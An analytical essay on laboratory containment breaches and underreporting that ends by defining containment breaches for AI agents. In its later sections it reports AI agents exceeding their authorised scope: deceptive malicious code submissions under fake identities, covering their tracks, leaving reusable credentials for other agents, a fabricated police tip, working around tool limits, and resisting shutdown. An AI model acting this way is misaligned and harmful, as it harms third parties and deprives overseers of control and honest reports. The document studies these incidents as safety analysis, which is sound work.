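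In the Canadian incidents from 2016 to 2022 that Balbontin and colleagues studied, about 3% of the exposed people had a confirmed or suspected infection. The American figure for 2024 was zero out of 945. The comparison is unfair because Canada's system covers many common microbes as well as the most dangerous ones, and its total includes suspected infections. Some laboratories may also discover an exposure only because a worker gets sick, which would raise the Canadian percentage. Still, the Canadian figure is a good reason not to treat the American result as the normal risk of a laboratory accident.

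### What no illnesses among 945 people can prove

If nobody out of 945 people fell ill, the risk to each was probably low, but it need not have been zero. Suppose that each person had the same chance *p* of falling ill, independently of everyone else. The chance that all 945 stayed well is then (1 − *p*)⁹⁴⁵. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

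(1 − *p*)⁹⁴⁵ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/945 ≈ 0.3%.

This shortcut is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. The result is about one illness for every 315 people. If the risk were higher than that, more than 95% of such years would have had at least one illness.

Lower risks could easily produce the same result. If the true risk were one in a thousand, for example, about 39% of years with 945 people would have no illnesses. One year without an illness is therefore too little evidence to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

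Adding data from 2020 and 2023 leaves the upper bound at about 0.3%. Laboratories provided medical services to 483 people in 2020 and 764 in 2023, and one worker fell ill in each of those years. Together with 2024, that makes two illnesses among 2,192 people. The extra illnesses roughly offset the effect of the larger sample.

The assumption that everyone had the same risk is clearly false, because the 945 people encountered different pathogens and toxins in different ways, from pricking a finger with a needle to standing near an open plate. Most were in diagnostic laboratories. For the 69 people in registered laboratories, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 4%. If only ten of the 945 had faced a particularly dangerous virus, the data would be compatible with a risk of about one in four for those ten.

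Outcomes for people in the same room are also linked. If a culture released no bacteria into the air, all five technicians nearby were safe for the same reason, and counting them as five separate tests exaggerates the evidence. The 945 people were involved in 224 releases. In the extreme case where everyone in a release had the same outcome, the bound would apply per release instead of per person, and would be about 1.3%.

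The 0.3% bound also describes the risk after preventive treatment, because many people receive antibiotics or other drugs before anyone can tell whether they are infected. The risk without treatment could be much higher. Nobody can work out that risk from the annual report, because the program does not publish how many of the 945 took preventive drugs and how many only had their temperature checked.

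There is also an error in the opposite direction. In the 2015 report, the agencies acknowledged that their cautious approach may have included people who never had contact with a live select agent. Because these people couldn't fall ill from an exposure that didn't happen, including them makes the average risk look lower than the risk to someone who did inhale the bacteria.

The bound is therefore useful mainly for reassuring a typical person on the list. A laboratory technician who learns three days after handling a sample that it contained *Brucella*, and who receives prompt care, has a small chance of falling ill. A level 4 laboratory can't use the bound to estimate how dangerous its next torn suit will be.

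### Who gets to read the reports

The select agent program publishes totals but very few details about individual releases. Its annual reports give the number of releases, exposures and people treated, but don't name the laboratories. The report for 2024 lists common causes of a release but not how many releases each one caused, although the report to Congress for 2020 had a table of those numbers.

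The public also waits a long time for this information. The Federal Select Agent Program (2024) published its figures for 2023 in October 2024, and those for 2024 appeared in September 2025. The CDC's released reports to Congress are similarly late, and the one for 2014 is dated February 2016. Before releasing them, the CDC removed some information under a federal law that exempts certain select agent records from disclosure.

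Secrecy makes sense here because a list of who holds anthrax and where would help a thief. But the cause of an incident, the equipment involved and the lessons learned are much less sensitive than a freezer's location. A biosafety officer who wants to know why centrifuge seals fail can learn almost nothing from a national total of 273.

NIH's draft, by contrast, would require institutions to post every incident report on a public website for at least five years, including the minor ones that never go to NIH. Institutions would write the reports in plain language as far as possible. Each report would name the scientist in charge of the research but nobody else involved, and would not identify the building or room.

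Institutions could remove trade secrets, private information and details that would directly compromise security. They could not remove widely available facts, and NIH's examples of these include the names of select agents used in research. This would prevent a university from hiding the name of a virus that its scientists had published papers about.

The draft's posting deadline allows long delays. For an incident that goes to NIH, the institution would have 30 days after NIH's final response to post both its report and the response. But the draft requires NIH to respond only "in a timely manner", so an institution could send its full report on day 30, wait six months for NIH and still comply. A short public notice soon after the accident would fix this without requiring anyone to publish an unfinished investigation.

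NIH would also publish an annual summary to help people identify trends. The draft does not require the summary to include the amount of research at each biosafety level, which would make it more useful by letting readers calculate rates. It is also unclear whether select agent accidents would appear on the public websites, because the draft makes an allowance for research that another agency regulates.

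### A national centre for near misses

The draft would establish a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, an independent, federally funded research centre, to collect and analyse data on laboratory incidents, near misses and anomalies. The centre would remove details that identify people or institutions. Its purpose would be to study biosafety itself, for example which procedures fail most often.

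Institutions could voluntarily submit confidential reports of near misses, backup equipment failures and problems with procedures, and could choose how much scientific detail to share. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident caused a release into the environment or a laboratory-acquired infection.

This could fill the gap that earlier cases exposed, where a first barrier fails, a second one holds and nobody reports the failure to the select agent program. A laboratory with a bad batch of centrifuge cups could tell the centre, which could look for similar failures elsewhere. It is less certain that the warning would reach other laboratories quickly, because the draft describes the centre's research in more detail than any duty to send alerts.

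The protection may also be narrower than it looks. At levels 3 and 4, an institution would already have to report many such equipment failures to NIH and publish the reports, and a confidential report to the centre presumably wouldn't remove that duty. The voluntary channel therefore seems most useful for problems that fall short of a reportable incident, such as a worn seal that a technician notices before use.

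A laboratory would also have to decide whether to report before knowing whether the protection would last. If it reported a small glove tear as a near miss and the worker turned out to be infected, the condition for NIH's promise would no longer hold. The promise in the draft also covers only NIH, not the select agent program.

The most secure laboratories will be difficult to anonymise. Only eight organisations had approval for level 4 work with select agents at the end of 2024, so readers could trace a report about a torn pressurised suit to a handful of places even with every name deleted. The centre could combine several years of such incidents before publishing them, but then other laboratories using the same type of suit might wait years to hear about the fault.

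## Why laboratory breaches go unreported

Official totals cover only the breaches that somebody noticed, recognised as reportable and passed on. Reporting can fail at any of these steps, and each failure needs a different remedy. For example, the threat of a fine may persuade a university to disclose an infection it would rather hide, but it can't make a factory disclose a leak that nobody there has noticed.

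| Case | Breach | First signs | Disclosure | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine factory, Lanzhou, China | 24 July to 20 August 2019 | Residents had symptoms from about September | Officials told the public on 26 December 2019 | 10,528 tested positive |
| CDC influenza laboratory, Atlanta | 17 January 2014 | Another laboratory raised the alarm on 23 May | CDC team told the select agent program on 9 July | No known exposures |
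| University of Wisconsin–Madison | 9 December 2019 | Staff noticed within seconds | University told the select agent program immediately and NIH's biosafety office on 10 February 2020 | One trainee, whose exposure is disputed |
| Texas A&M University | 9 February 2006 | Tests confirmed an infection on 16 April | University told the CDC about a year later | One infected worker, and others possibly exposed |

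### A leak that nobody noticed

The Lanzhou factory used expired disinfectant while making a brucellosis vaccine, so live bacteria escaped in its exhaust. The leak lasted about four weeks, according to Yicai Global's *China's Lanzhou Reports Over 3,200 Brucellosis Cases Due to Vaccine Lab Fumes*. Staff at a veterinary research institute next door caught the disease, and AsiaNews (2020) reported that the institute stopped all work to look for the source. The institute could not explain why people who never touched animals had brucellosis. Its staff learned that the bacteria came from the factory only at an official briefing on 26 December.

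A reporting rule could have helped during the leak only if someone at the factory had first checked whether the disinfectant had expired. Afterwards, the company initially covered up the leak and local authorities played it down, according to Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020). Thousands of patients could not get a diagnosis for months and missed the period when treatment works best.

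Officials first said about 200 of 4,000 people tested had antibodies. After a Caixin investigation in September 2020, the city expanded testing, and by the end of November 10,528 of about 70,000 people had tested positive. Some of them may have caught brucellosis elsewhere, because antibodies can also reveal an older infection, but the first official figure was far too low. The factory closed in December 2019 and lost its licence to make the vaccine the next month. Its owner later agreed to pay victims 80 million yuan, about $12 million.

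### A mistake that stayed within the team

In January 2014 a scientist at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1, a strain that kills poultry and can kill people. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) reconstructed the morning from door and freezer records. The scientist left 51 minutes after last opening the freezer, although the work needed at least 90 minutes, and admitted rushing to make a noon meeting.

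In March the laboratory sent some of the mixture to an Agriculture Department poultry laboratory, where chickens died unexpectedly. The poultry laboratory identified H5N1 and told the CDC team on 23 May. The team confirmed the result that day, but its leader did not tell a supervisor for another month. The select agent program learned of it on 9 July, 47 days after the confirmation.

The team leader had reasoned that there was no release, because both laboratories had handled the virus under containment strict enough for H5N1. This is a defensible interpretation of "release", and it resembles the program's reasoning about the centrifuge that leaked inside a cabinet. But the CDC had broken a different rule by moving a select agent to another institution without the required approval. It had also used the mixture in an animal facility not registered for select agents.

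The leader had completed the required training, but none of its practice scenarios resembled this incident. The CDC's review also found that official guidance did not list an unauthorised transfer as a reportable release. Meanwhile, a second CDC team kept working with the mixture without knowing what was in it, and found out only after asking about strange test results.

The review found no known exposures, and the CDC closed the laboratory until it could make improvements. Richard Ebright, a biologist quoted in The Western Producer's *Sloppy science blamed for U.S. bird flu scare*, called for a civil or criminal investigation into the failure to report. The CDC, which was judging its own staff, concluded that the delay did not appear deliberate, and the evidence fits that conclusion. A clearer list of reportable events would probably have done more to shorten the delay than a prosecution.

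### The loose air hose

In December 2019, a trainee at the University of Wisconsin–Madison was watching two colleagues take nasal samples from ferrets in an H5N1 experiment. During a pause, the hose that supplied filtered air to the trainee's respirator came loose. Somebody reconnected it within seconds. The university quarantined the trainee and immediately notified the select agent program, but decided it did not have to tell NIH's biosafety office.

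At level 3, NIH requires immediate notice of a potential exposure, and the university concluded that there hadn't been one. In its eventual incident report, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2020) gave six reasons:

- Staff had handled the ferrets inside a safety cabinet.
- The cabinet was working properly.
- The ferrets had spent only about a day with infected animals and were not yet shedding virus.
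- The ferrets were back in primary containment when the hose came loose.
- Staff had already disinfected the equipment and their protective clothing.
- The trainee would have breathed air that was already filtered and still inside the hood.

The university's medical advisers agreed. Wisconsin Republicans in Congress disagreed, writing in a 2023 letter published by WisPolitics that the accident had potentially exposed the trainee to H5N1.

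The university makes a strong case that the risk was tiny. But NIH does not define how small a chance of exposure still counts as "potential", so the university made that judgement about an accident in its own laboratory. The quarantine also weakens its argument, because in the select agent program's training, a fever watch after a 30-second power cut was enough to make the incident reportable.

The university did tell NIH about the accident before filing a formal report. Ackerman (2023), writing on the university's behalf in *Responding to Congressional inquiry related to oversight of research*, said the laboratory spoke to the NIH institute funding the work within days and sent it a written summary on 19 December. In late January, NIH's biosafety office recommended a formal report, and the university filed one 63 days after the accident. The office replied in March that the response to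 the incident appeared appropriate, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Dec. 9, 2019*.

Whether the university broke the rule is therefore still unsettled. NIH asked the university for a report it had thought unnecessary, but did not tell the university that an exposure had occurred. The 2026 draft would probably have prevented the dispute, because it covers equipment failures at level 3 even when a backup works.

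### The infection that Texas A&M did not report

In February 2006 a Texas A&M worker was cleaning a chamber that researchers had used to spray *Brucella* into the air. She normally worked with tuberculosis bacteria, which usually infect people through the lungs, so she wore a respirator and loose-fitting glasses. *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes, and investigators concluded that she was infected that way. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, described the case in its 2007 testimony *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*.

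More than six weeks passed before she fell ill, and her doctor first diagnosed flu. She remembered the experiment only after a specialist found an unknown microbe in her blood. A state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April, and she told the university. The university had to tell the CDC immediately but took about a year to do so. When GAO staff visited in November 2006 and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, officials who knew about the case did not mention it.

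The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, eventually found the *Brucella* case in documents it had obtained under freedom-of-information law. Texas A&M said it had believed it needed to report only confirmed illnesses, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). That might explain why it had not reported other workers with antibodies to the Q fever bacterium, but not why it had not reported the *Brucella* case, which was a confirmed illness.

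The CDC stopped Texas A&M's *Brucella* work in April 2007 and later all its work with select agents. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay a $1 million fine, which an official called the largest ever for select agent violations, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* reported that most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000.

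It is hard to tell how much of this penalty was for failing to report exposures, because that was only one of the 13 allegations in the government's record of penalties. Others included poor inventories and unapproved experiments. The university denied liability as part of the settlement.

### How much goes unreported

A count of reports can't reveal how many are missing. Researchers need a second source of information, and usually they ask workers.

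*Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* (Lessa, Succi and da Silva, 2025) checked official records for 29 accidents between 2014 and 2019, described by workers who volunteered for the study at a Brazilian institute that breeds laboratory animals. Thirteen of the accidents (45%) were missing from the records. The workers thought they had failed to report only 11, so asking people whether they filed a report may understate underreporting.

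The accidents missing from the records were often small. Workers described five scratches, none of which had been recorded, although an animal can pass on an infection through a scratch. When the researchers asked 14 workers why they had not reported an accident, eight said it was minor.

Only 53 of the institute's 134 animal workers took part, and some had to remember events from six years earlier. The 29 accidents included falls, burns and two headbutts from horses. The 45% figure is therefore good evidence that workers leave many accidents unreported, but it is not an estimate of how many pathogen exposures go unreported in American laboratories. *Assessment of biological hazards in a laboratory in Boa Vista, Roraima* found that only 37.5% of workers who had accidents formally reported them, but so few workers had accidents that one more report would have changed the figure noticeably.

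Larger studies cover hospital staff. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (2026), nurses at one infectious disease hospital recalled 747 exposures over a year and said they had not formally reported 373 of them. Nurses who felt safe speaking up and secure in their jobs were less likely to leave exposures unreported, but recent biosafety training made no clear difference. Hospital wards differ from research laboratories, but nurses and laboratory technicians have much the same worries about reporting a needle-stick.

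Reviews of published infections begin with people who have already fallen ill. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and online reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 laboratory-acquired infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. The escapes included one from a Beijing institute in 2004, which led to 11 cases of SARS and 747 possible exposures.

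These totals are a poor measure of how often infections happen. The review left out exposures that caused no infection, and 109 of its 309 cases came from a single American *Salmonella* outbreak in teaching and clinical laboratories. The United States accounted for 238 cases, probably in part because its laboratories and health agencies publish more. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their figures may be only a small part of the total. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, no earlier list of such events is complete either.

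In 2000, two American microbiologists died after catching a meningitis-causing bacterium at work. Investigators then found 14 earlier laboratory infections that had gone unreported, eight of them fatal. GAO's *Biological Laboratories* (2010) argues that the two deaths might have been prevented if other laboratories had known about those cases. The bacterium is not a select agent, so even full compliance with the select agent rules would not have alerted other laboratories to the earlier infections.

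GAO's evidence is more useful for understanding why breaches go unreported than for estimating how many do. For its 2007 testimony, GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies, visited laboratories and studied three incidents that were already public. None of the agencies knew how many level 3 laboratories the country had, so nobody could calculate a national rate. Canada has mandatory reporting and nine years of reports on standard forms, but *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* says that nobody can estimate how much goes unreported there.

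### Reasons to stay quiet

Laboratory workers who have accidents often expect to be blamed. GAO's 2007 testimony describes a general belief that a worker who catches an infection in a laboratory is almost always at fault. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* warns that managers may also ignore workers' concerns or make staff too afraid of reprisals to report accidents.

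The institution has its own reasons not to report a breach. A report may attract bad publicity or worry the agency that funds the research, which could suspend the work or give less money next time. The laboratory that reports soon faces these consequences, while most of the benefit goes to other laboratories that can avoid the same mistake.

Paperwork deters reporting most when the accident is small. A worker may have to spend an hour on forms for a shallow scratch that took a minute to wash. Only one of the 14 Brazilian workers complained directly about bureaucracy, but those who dismissed an accident as minor may also have been thinking about the effort of reporting it.

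Vague rules let people decide that no report is due. After the *Brucella* case came to light, Texas A&M began reporting workers with raised levels of antibodies to the Q fever bacterium. It later stopped because it decided that such workers counted as exposed only once they had symptoms. Only about half of infected people develop symptoms, so this definition would miss many infections. The CDC objected that waiting for symptoms could endanger a worker's life. There was some real room for disagreement, though, because antibodies don't show when or where someone encountered the bacterium, and one worker had previously had a job at a clinical laboratory in China where it was present.

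### Punishment or confidentiality

Penalties work best against deliberate silence, but they have to be large if concealment is hard to detect. Suppose that reporting would cost a laboratory an amount *C* in lost work and bad publicity, and that hiding the breach carries a probability *q* of discovery and a penalty *F*. A laboratory that cared only about money would report if

*q* × *F* > *C*.

If reporting costs $200,000 and the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $2 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. In 2007, GAO gave the maximum penalty for an organisation as $500,000 per violation, which would be enough only if the chance of discovery exceeded 40%. Laboratories also care about their staff and reputations, so many will report without this pressure.

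In this calculation, the effect of a penalty also depends on what it punishes. A fine for hiding an accident raises *F* and encourages reporting, but a fine for the accident itself raises *C* and discourages reporting, because a laboratory that reports the accident risks the fine. Regulators sometimes have to punish a dangerous laboratory anyway, but they can make clear that prompt disclosure will reduce the penalty and concealment will increase it.

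The Texas A&M case is only weak evidence that fines deter. The university's president proposed the large payment so that research could resume sooner, which suggests that the suspension hurt the university more than the fine did. Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, thought the publicity was the greater penalty. National reports rose steeply over the next few years, but the increase came mostly from diagnostic laboratories, so the fine probably caused little of it.

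Confidential reporting lowers *C* instead. The recipient knows who filed the report but doesn't reveal it, unlike anonymous reporting, where even the recipient doesn't know. After studying reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and health care, GAO recommended in 2010 that Congress consider a voluntary system open to every laboratory worker, with strong protection for the people who use it. It also suggested limited immunity to encourage reports under the select agent rules. The health department, which includes the CDC, disagreed with two of GAO's three recommendations for the select agent system, while the Agriculture Department accepted all three.

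An anonymous report may feel safer to the person who files it, but after an exposure, nobody can offer antibiotics to an unnamed worker or ask them which batch of gloves tore. Confidential reporting is therefore better for exposures. Anonymous channels suit reports of problems such as a worn seal or a manager who tells staff to skip a safety check.

A direct channel from workers to the CDC might have helped at Texas A&M, where the infected worker told the university but the university did not pass the report on. Such a channel would make it much harder for an institution to keep an infection secret.

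Inspections have a mixed record of finding unreported breaches. CDC inspectors visited Texas A&M 13 days after the *Brucella* exposure and recorded 47 problems, but they were unlikely to find the exposure because even the worker didn't know about it. Investigators who returned in 2007 looked at medical records and found the antibody results that the university had not reported. An inspector who compares clinic records with incident reports is more likely to detect concealment than one who only tours the building. Routine checks of supplies could also catch expired disinfectant before anything leaks. But inspections are occasional, and GAO noted in 2009 that federal oversight still relied partly on laboratories to monitor themselves. Richard Besser, a senior CDC official, had already said in Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007) that regulators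 worried about infections that nobody reported.

Compulsory publication lets outsiders do some of the checking. Journalists in Lanzhou and a watchdog in Texas exposed what officials had kept quiet. At present, outsiders often have to request the documents. The Intercept (2022) used records requests, some made by two researchers, to obtain more than 5,500 pages of incident reports to NIH covering 2004 to 2021. *Dangerous lab leaks happen far more often than the public is aware* criticizes Wisconsin for never telling the public or state and local health officials about the air hose. Publishing reports routinely would largely fix this problem, but it can't reveal accidents that laboratories never record.

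Publication also increases the embarrassment that discourages reporting. The best compromise is probably to publish what happened and what the laboratory changed, while protecting the identity of whoever reported the breach. Regulators could reserve their heaviest penalties for institutions that knew about a reportable breach and hid it. This would do little for honest disputes like Wisconsin's, which need a clearer rule for when a report is required.

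### What laboratories told NIH

NIH lists 24 sessions about its new biosafety policy, held between September 2025 and April 2026. It did not publish the draft until August, so the sessions were not responses to the proposal that institutions post every incident report.

University safety staff met with NIH on 17 February 2026. In its summary of the meeting, NIH (2026) lists suggestions for anonymous, non-punitive reporting and an online portal. One participant or group wanted reporting requirements to depend on risk, and another wanted institutions' biosafety committees to decide which incidents were important enough to report to NIH. The summary presents these as individual comments and doesn't record how many people agreed.

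Letting committees decide whether to report an incident would save time, but it would also give more discretion to the institution that faces the consequences of a report. The Wisconsin case shows how hard it is to judge "potential" exposure even when the people involved act quickly and explain their reasoning. A committee's decision not to report would be easier to trust if NIH could see a sample of the incidents the committee hadn't reported.

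State and local public health laboratories met NIH eight days later. According to NIH (2026), they stressed that oversight should reflect the data in incident reports, and asked about overlapping regulations and whether they would get extra resources. Using the data makes sense, but a low number of reports may mean either that a laboratory is safe or that its staff are afraid to report incidents. If NIH relaxed oversight wherever reports were rare, it could reward laboratories for failing to report.

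The August draft adopts some of these ideas, including confidential reports of near misses, but it describes those reports as coming from institutions. They might not help a worker whose managers don't want an incident reported. Naming only the lead scientist in public reports protects the technician who spilled the sample, but a junior researcher who reported a spill would be putting their supervisor's name on a public website. NIH could avoid this by having institutions name the project instead.

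## What counts as a containment breach by an AI system

Wisconsin's loose air hose led to a dispute because NIH had never defined a "potential" exposure. AI developers have the more basic problem of defining a breach at all, because much of what contains an AI agent is a set of permissions and instructions. That definition has to come before any requirement to report breaches.

An AI containment breach occurs when an AI system's action takes effect outside its authorised scope, or when the system deprives its overseers of a means of seeing, correcting or stopping it. A breach doesn't require damage or intent. The definition of an AI control failure is similar, but it also covers attempts to act outside the authorised scope that a control stops completely.

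### From laboratory terms to AI terms

The table matches each laboratory term with its AI counterpart, using the example of a coding agent that is allowed to edit only one project's files.

| Laboratory | AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Authorised scope | The agent has permission to edit one project |
| Release | Effect outside that scope | It changes a file in another project |
| Exposure | Third party or live system reached | The changed file runs a customer's website |
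| Infection | Resulting damage | The website stops taking orders |
| Loss | Copies or credentials unaccounted for | The agent saved the customer's password, and nobody knows where |

Authorised scope is only a loose match for a physical barrier, because instructions may lack the visible edge of a biosafety cabinet. They may be vague or may not mention the action the agent takes. Bouke lets the operator or the technical environment set the scope and disregards the agent's intent. Investigators can then compare the agent's actions with its permissions without establishing a motive, although the result will be unclear if the permissions are.

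A pathogen has to cross a barrier to be released, whereas an AI system usually keeps running on the same computers while its actions take effect elsewhere. Investigators should therefore look for effects outside the system's permitted scope, even if the model never left those computers. Reading a forbidden file counts as an effect because it gives the system information it wasn't supposed to use.

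For AI systems, "exposure" needs a limit that the laboratory term doesn't. Agents routinely load public web pages, so reaching a live system should count as exposure only if the action that reached it was outside the agent's scope. Laboratories have to include people who were merely near a spill, because nobody can see where the droplets went. AI investigators should have to guess less often, because a complete log shows which accounts and servers an agent reached.

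Damage from an AI system is a broader category than infection and can include deleted data, stolen money or wasted police time. It also doesn't usually multiply the way a virus can, passing from one person to the next without any further mistake by the laboratory. The closest AI parallel to contagion is an agent that leaves instructions which other agents then follow.

The biosafety idea of loss applies well to AI, but the idea of recovery doesn't. A laboratory that finds a missing vial with its seal intact has its pathogen back, but a developer that finds a leaked password can't tell who copied it, so the loss ends only when somebody changes the password. A stolen copy of a model is worse, because nobody can make the copy useless by changing the original.

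### A security test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a detailed account of one breach in August 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them. In each of 122 runs, an agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the most the models could do.

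In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

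One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages explained how to reuse accounts and materials it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that some actions had a limited real-world effect and that several attempts came close to succeeding.

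The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and went undetected for about three days because nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI then told GitHub, helped it remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted, and published its account on 4 August.

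Defining a breach as acting outside authorised scope makes more sense than defining it as escaping a sandbox. AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to, so under the second definition there would have been no breach. But AISI had provided the internet connection for downloading tools, and the agents used it to act against strangers.

The maintainer's refusal prevented damage, but it was not part of AISI's containment. In laboratory terms, the maintainer had already been exposed, and the refusal worked like an immune response. The accounts that later agents reused fit the category of loss, because for up to three days AISI didn't know about them and anyone who found the messages could use them.

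AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had resumed most testing by 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

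### What the model took to be real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated versions of the test to study why the model had acted this way. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

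In Rowe's blank cartridge example, Beth thought the gun was loaded when it wasn't. Conversely, Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real. If a breach depended on what the system believed, AISI would have had to determine when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, which its August report left open. Under a definition based on effects, AISI only had to establish that the maintainer was a real person.

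The model's reasoning still matters for working out the cause. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to a failure of operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In October, AISI (2026) still described the events as a serious incident, although they had caused no real-world harm.

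### A false tip about a murder

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed less severe breaches from its own tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

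On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the Philadelphia police tip form there. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, in which the sender claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The page didn't describe a suspect, and the model had made up the sighting.

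The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and then found it in the website's records. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It also said technology companies must keep their systems from giving false information to law enforcement, because unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

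Here too, the last safeguard belonged to the recipient. The police spam filter caught the tip, so the delay did not change what happened to it. If the tip had got past the filter, detectives could have spent 81 days following a false lead before anyone told them it was invented.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour it disclosed as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

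An AI agent that gets around a limit on a page-fetching tool has committed a breach under the definition, even if nobody outside the company would object. This counts even if the limit had little practical importance, because an agent that decides for itself which limits matter is hard to contain.

### An audit of 22 incidents

Bouke's audit of AI incidents covers January 2025 to 26 September 2026, so it includes the UK test but not Anthropic's October disclosures. An incident counted only if a language-model agent using tools had "produced or attempted an effect" outside the scope its operator had authorized, whether or not it caused harm. A primary source, such as a report from the developer, the evaluator or a regulator, also had to document the incident. Press coverage alone was not enough.

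Twenty-two incidents qualified. Twelve occurred in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one, the deletion of a company's live database in July 2025, happened during ordinary use by customers.

Twenty of the 22 cases had an effect outside the sanctioned scope. The other two were experiments whose effects could not leave the sandbox. One studied whether models would resist being shut down, and in the other a Claude model contacted regulators and the media without permission.

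The largest incident began in an OpenAI evaluation. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that the agents knew the intrusion was out of scope.

The success rate of 20 out of 22 applies only to recorded attempts. Failed attempts rarely appear in the record because developers usually investigate and write a report after something has already happened. The single deployment case probably also reflects who publishes reports more than where breaches occur. AI developers and government institutes have published long accounts of their own tests, but a business whose agent opened the wrong database has little reason to do the same.

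The audit is more useful for showing how breaches happen. In 19 of the incidents, the agent had an open route to the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, and in 13, according to the reports, it carried on instead of stopping or asking for help. Bouke's judgements about whether an agent could have completed its task within its limits are less reliable, because a second reviewer agreed with only 55% of them, mostly because the reports were unclear.

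### Misconduct inside a simulation

A spill inside a safety cabinet is a good comparison for the harder cases, because the pathogen has left its tube but hasn't passed the primary barrier. Under the select agent rules, a laboratory has to report such a spill only if somebody was exposed.

After the July incident, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, would behave the same way. In the tests, language models simulated the entire outside world, including every website and person (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

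A failure in such a test should not count as a breach. It is even further from a release than a spill inside a biosafety cabinet, where a live pathogen could still get out if the fan stopped. The test is more like a safety drill in which a trainee handles a tube of coloured water. If the trainee spills it, the instructor learns something important, but no pathogen escapes.

Counting simulated misconduct as a breach would also discourage testing, because a developer could lower its breach count by running fewer tests. Such misconduct should be recorded as a test finding, and developers should take it seriously. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of a model's failings, even when the model's reasoning includes the possibility that the situation is simulated.

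The answer changes once an action reaches something real. The UK test was also an artificial challenge, but the maintainer had never agreed to take part.

### A limit the operator set wrongly

Anthropic disclosed four other incidents that began with a mistake by the operators. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models taking part in security tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

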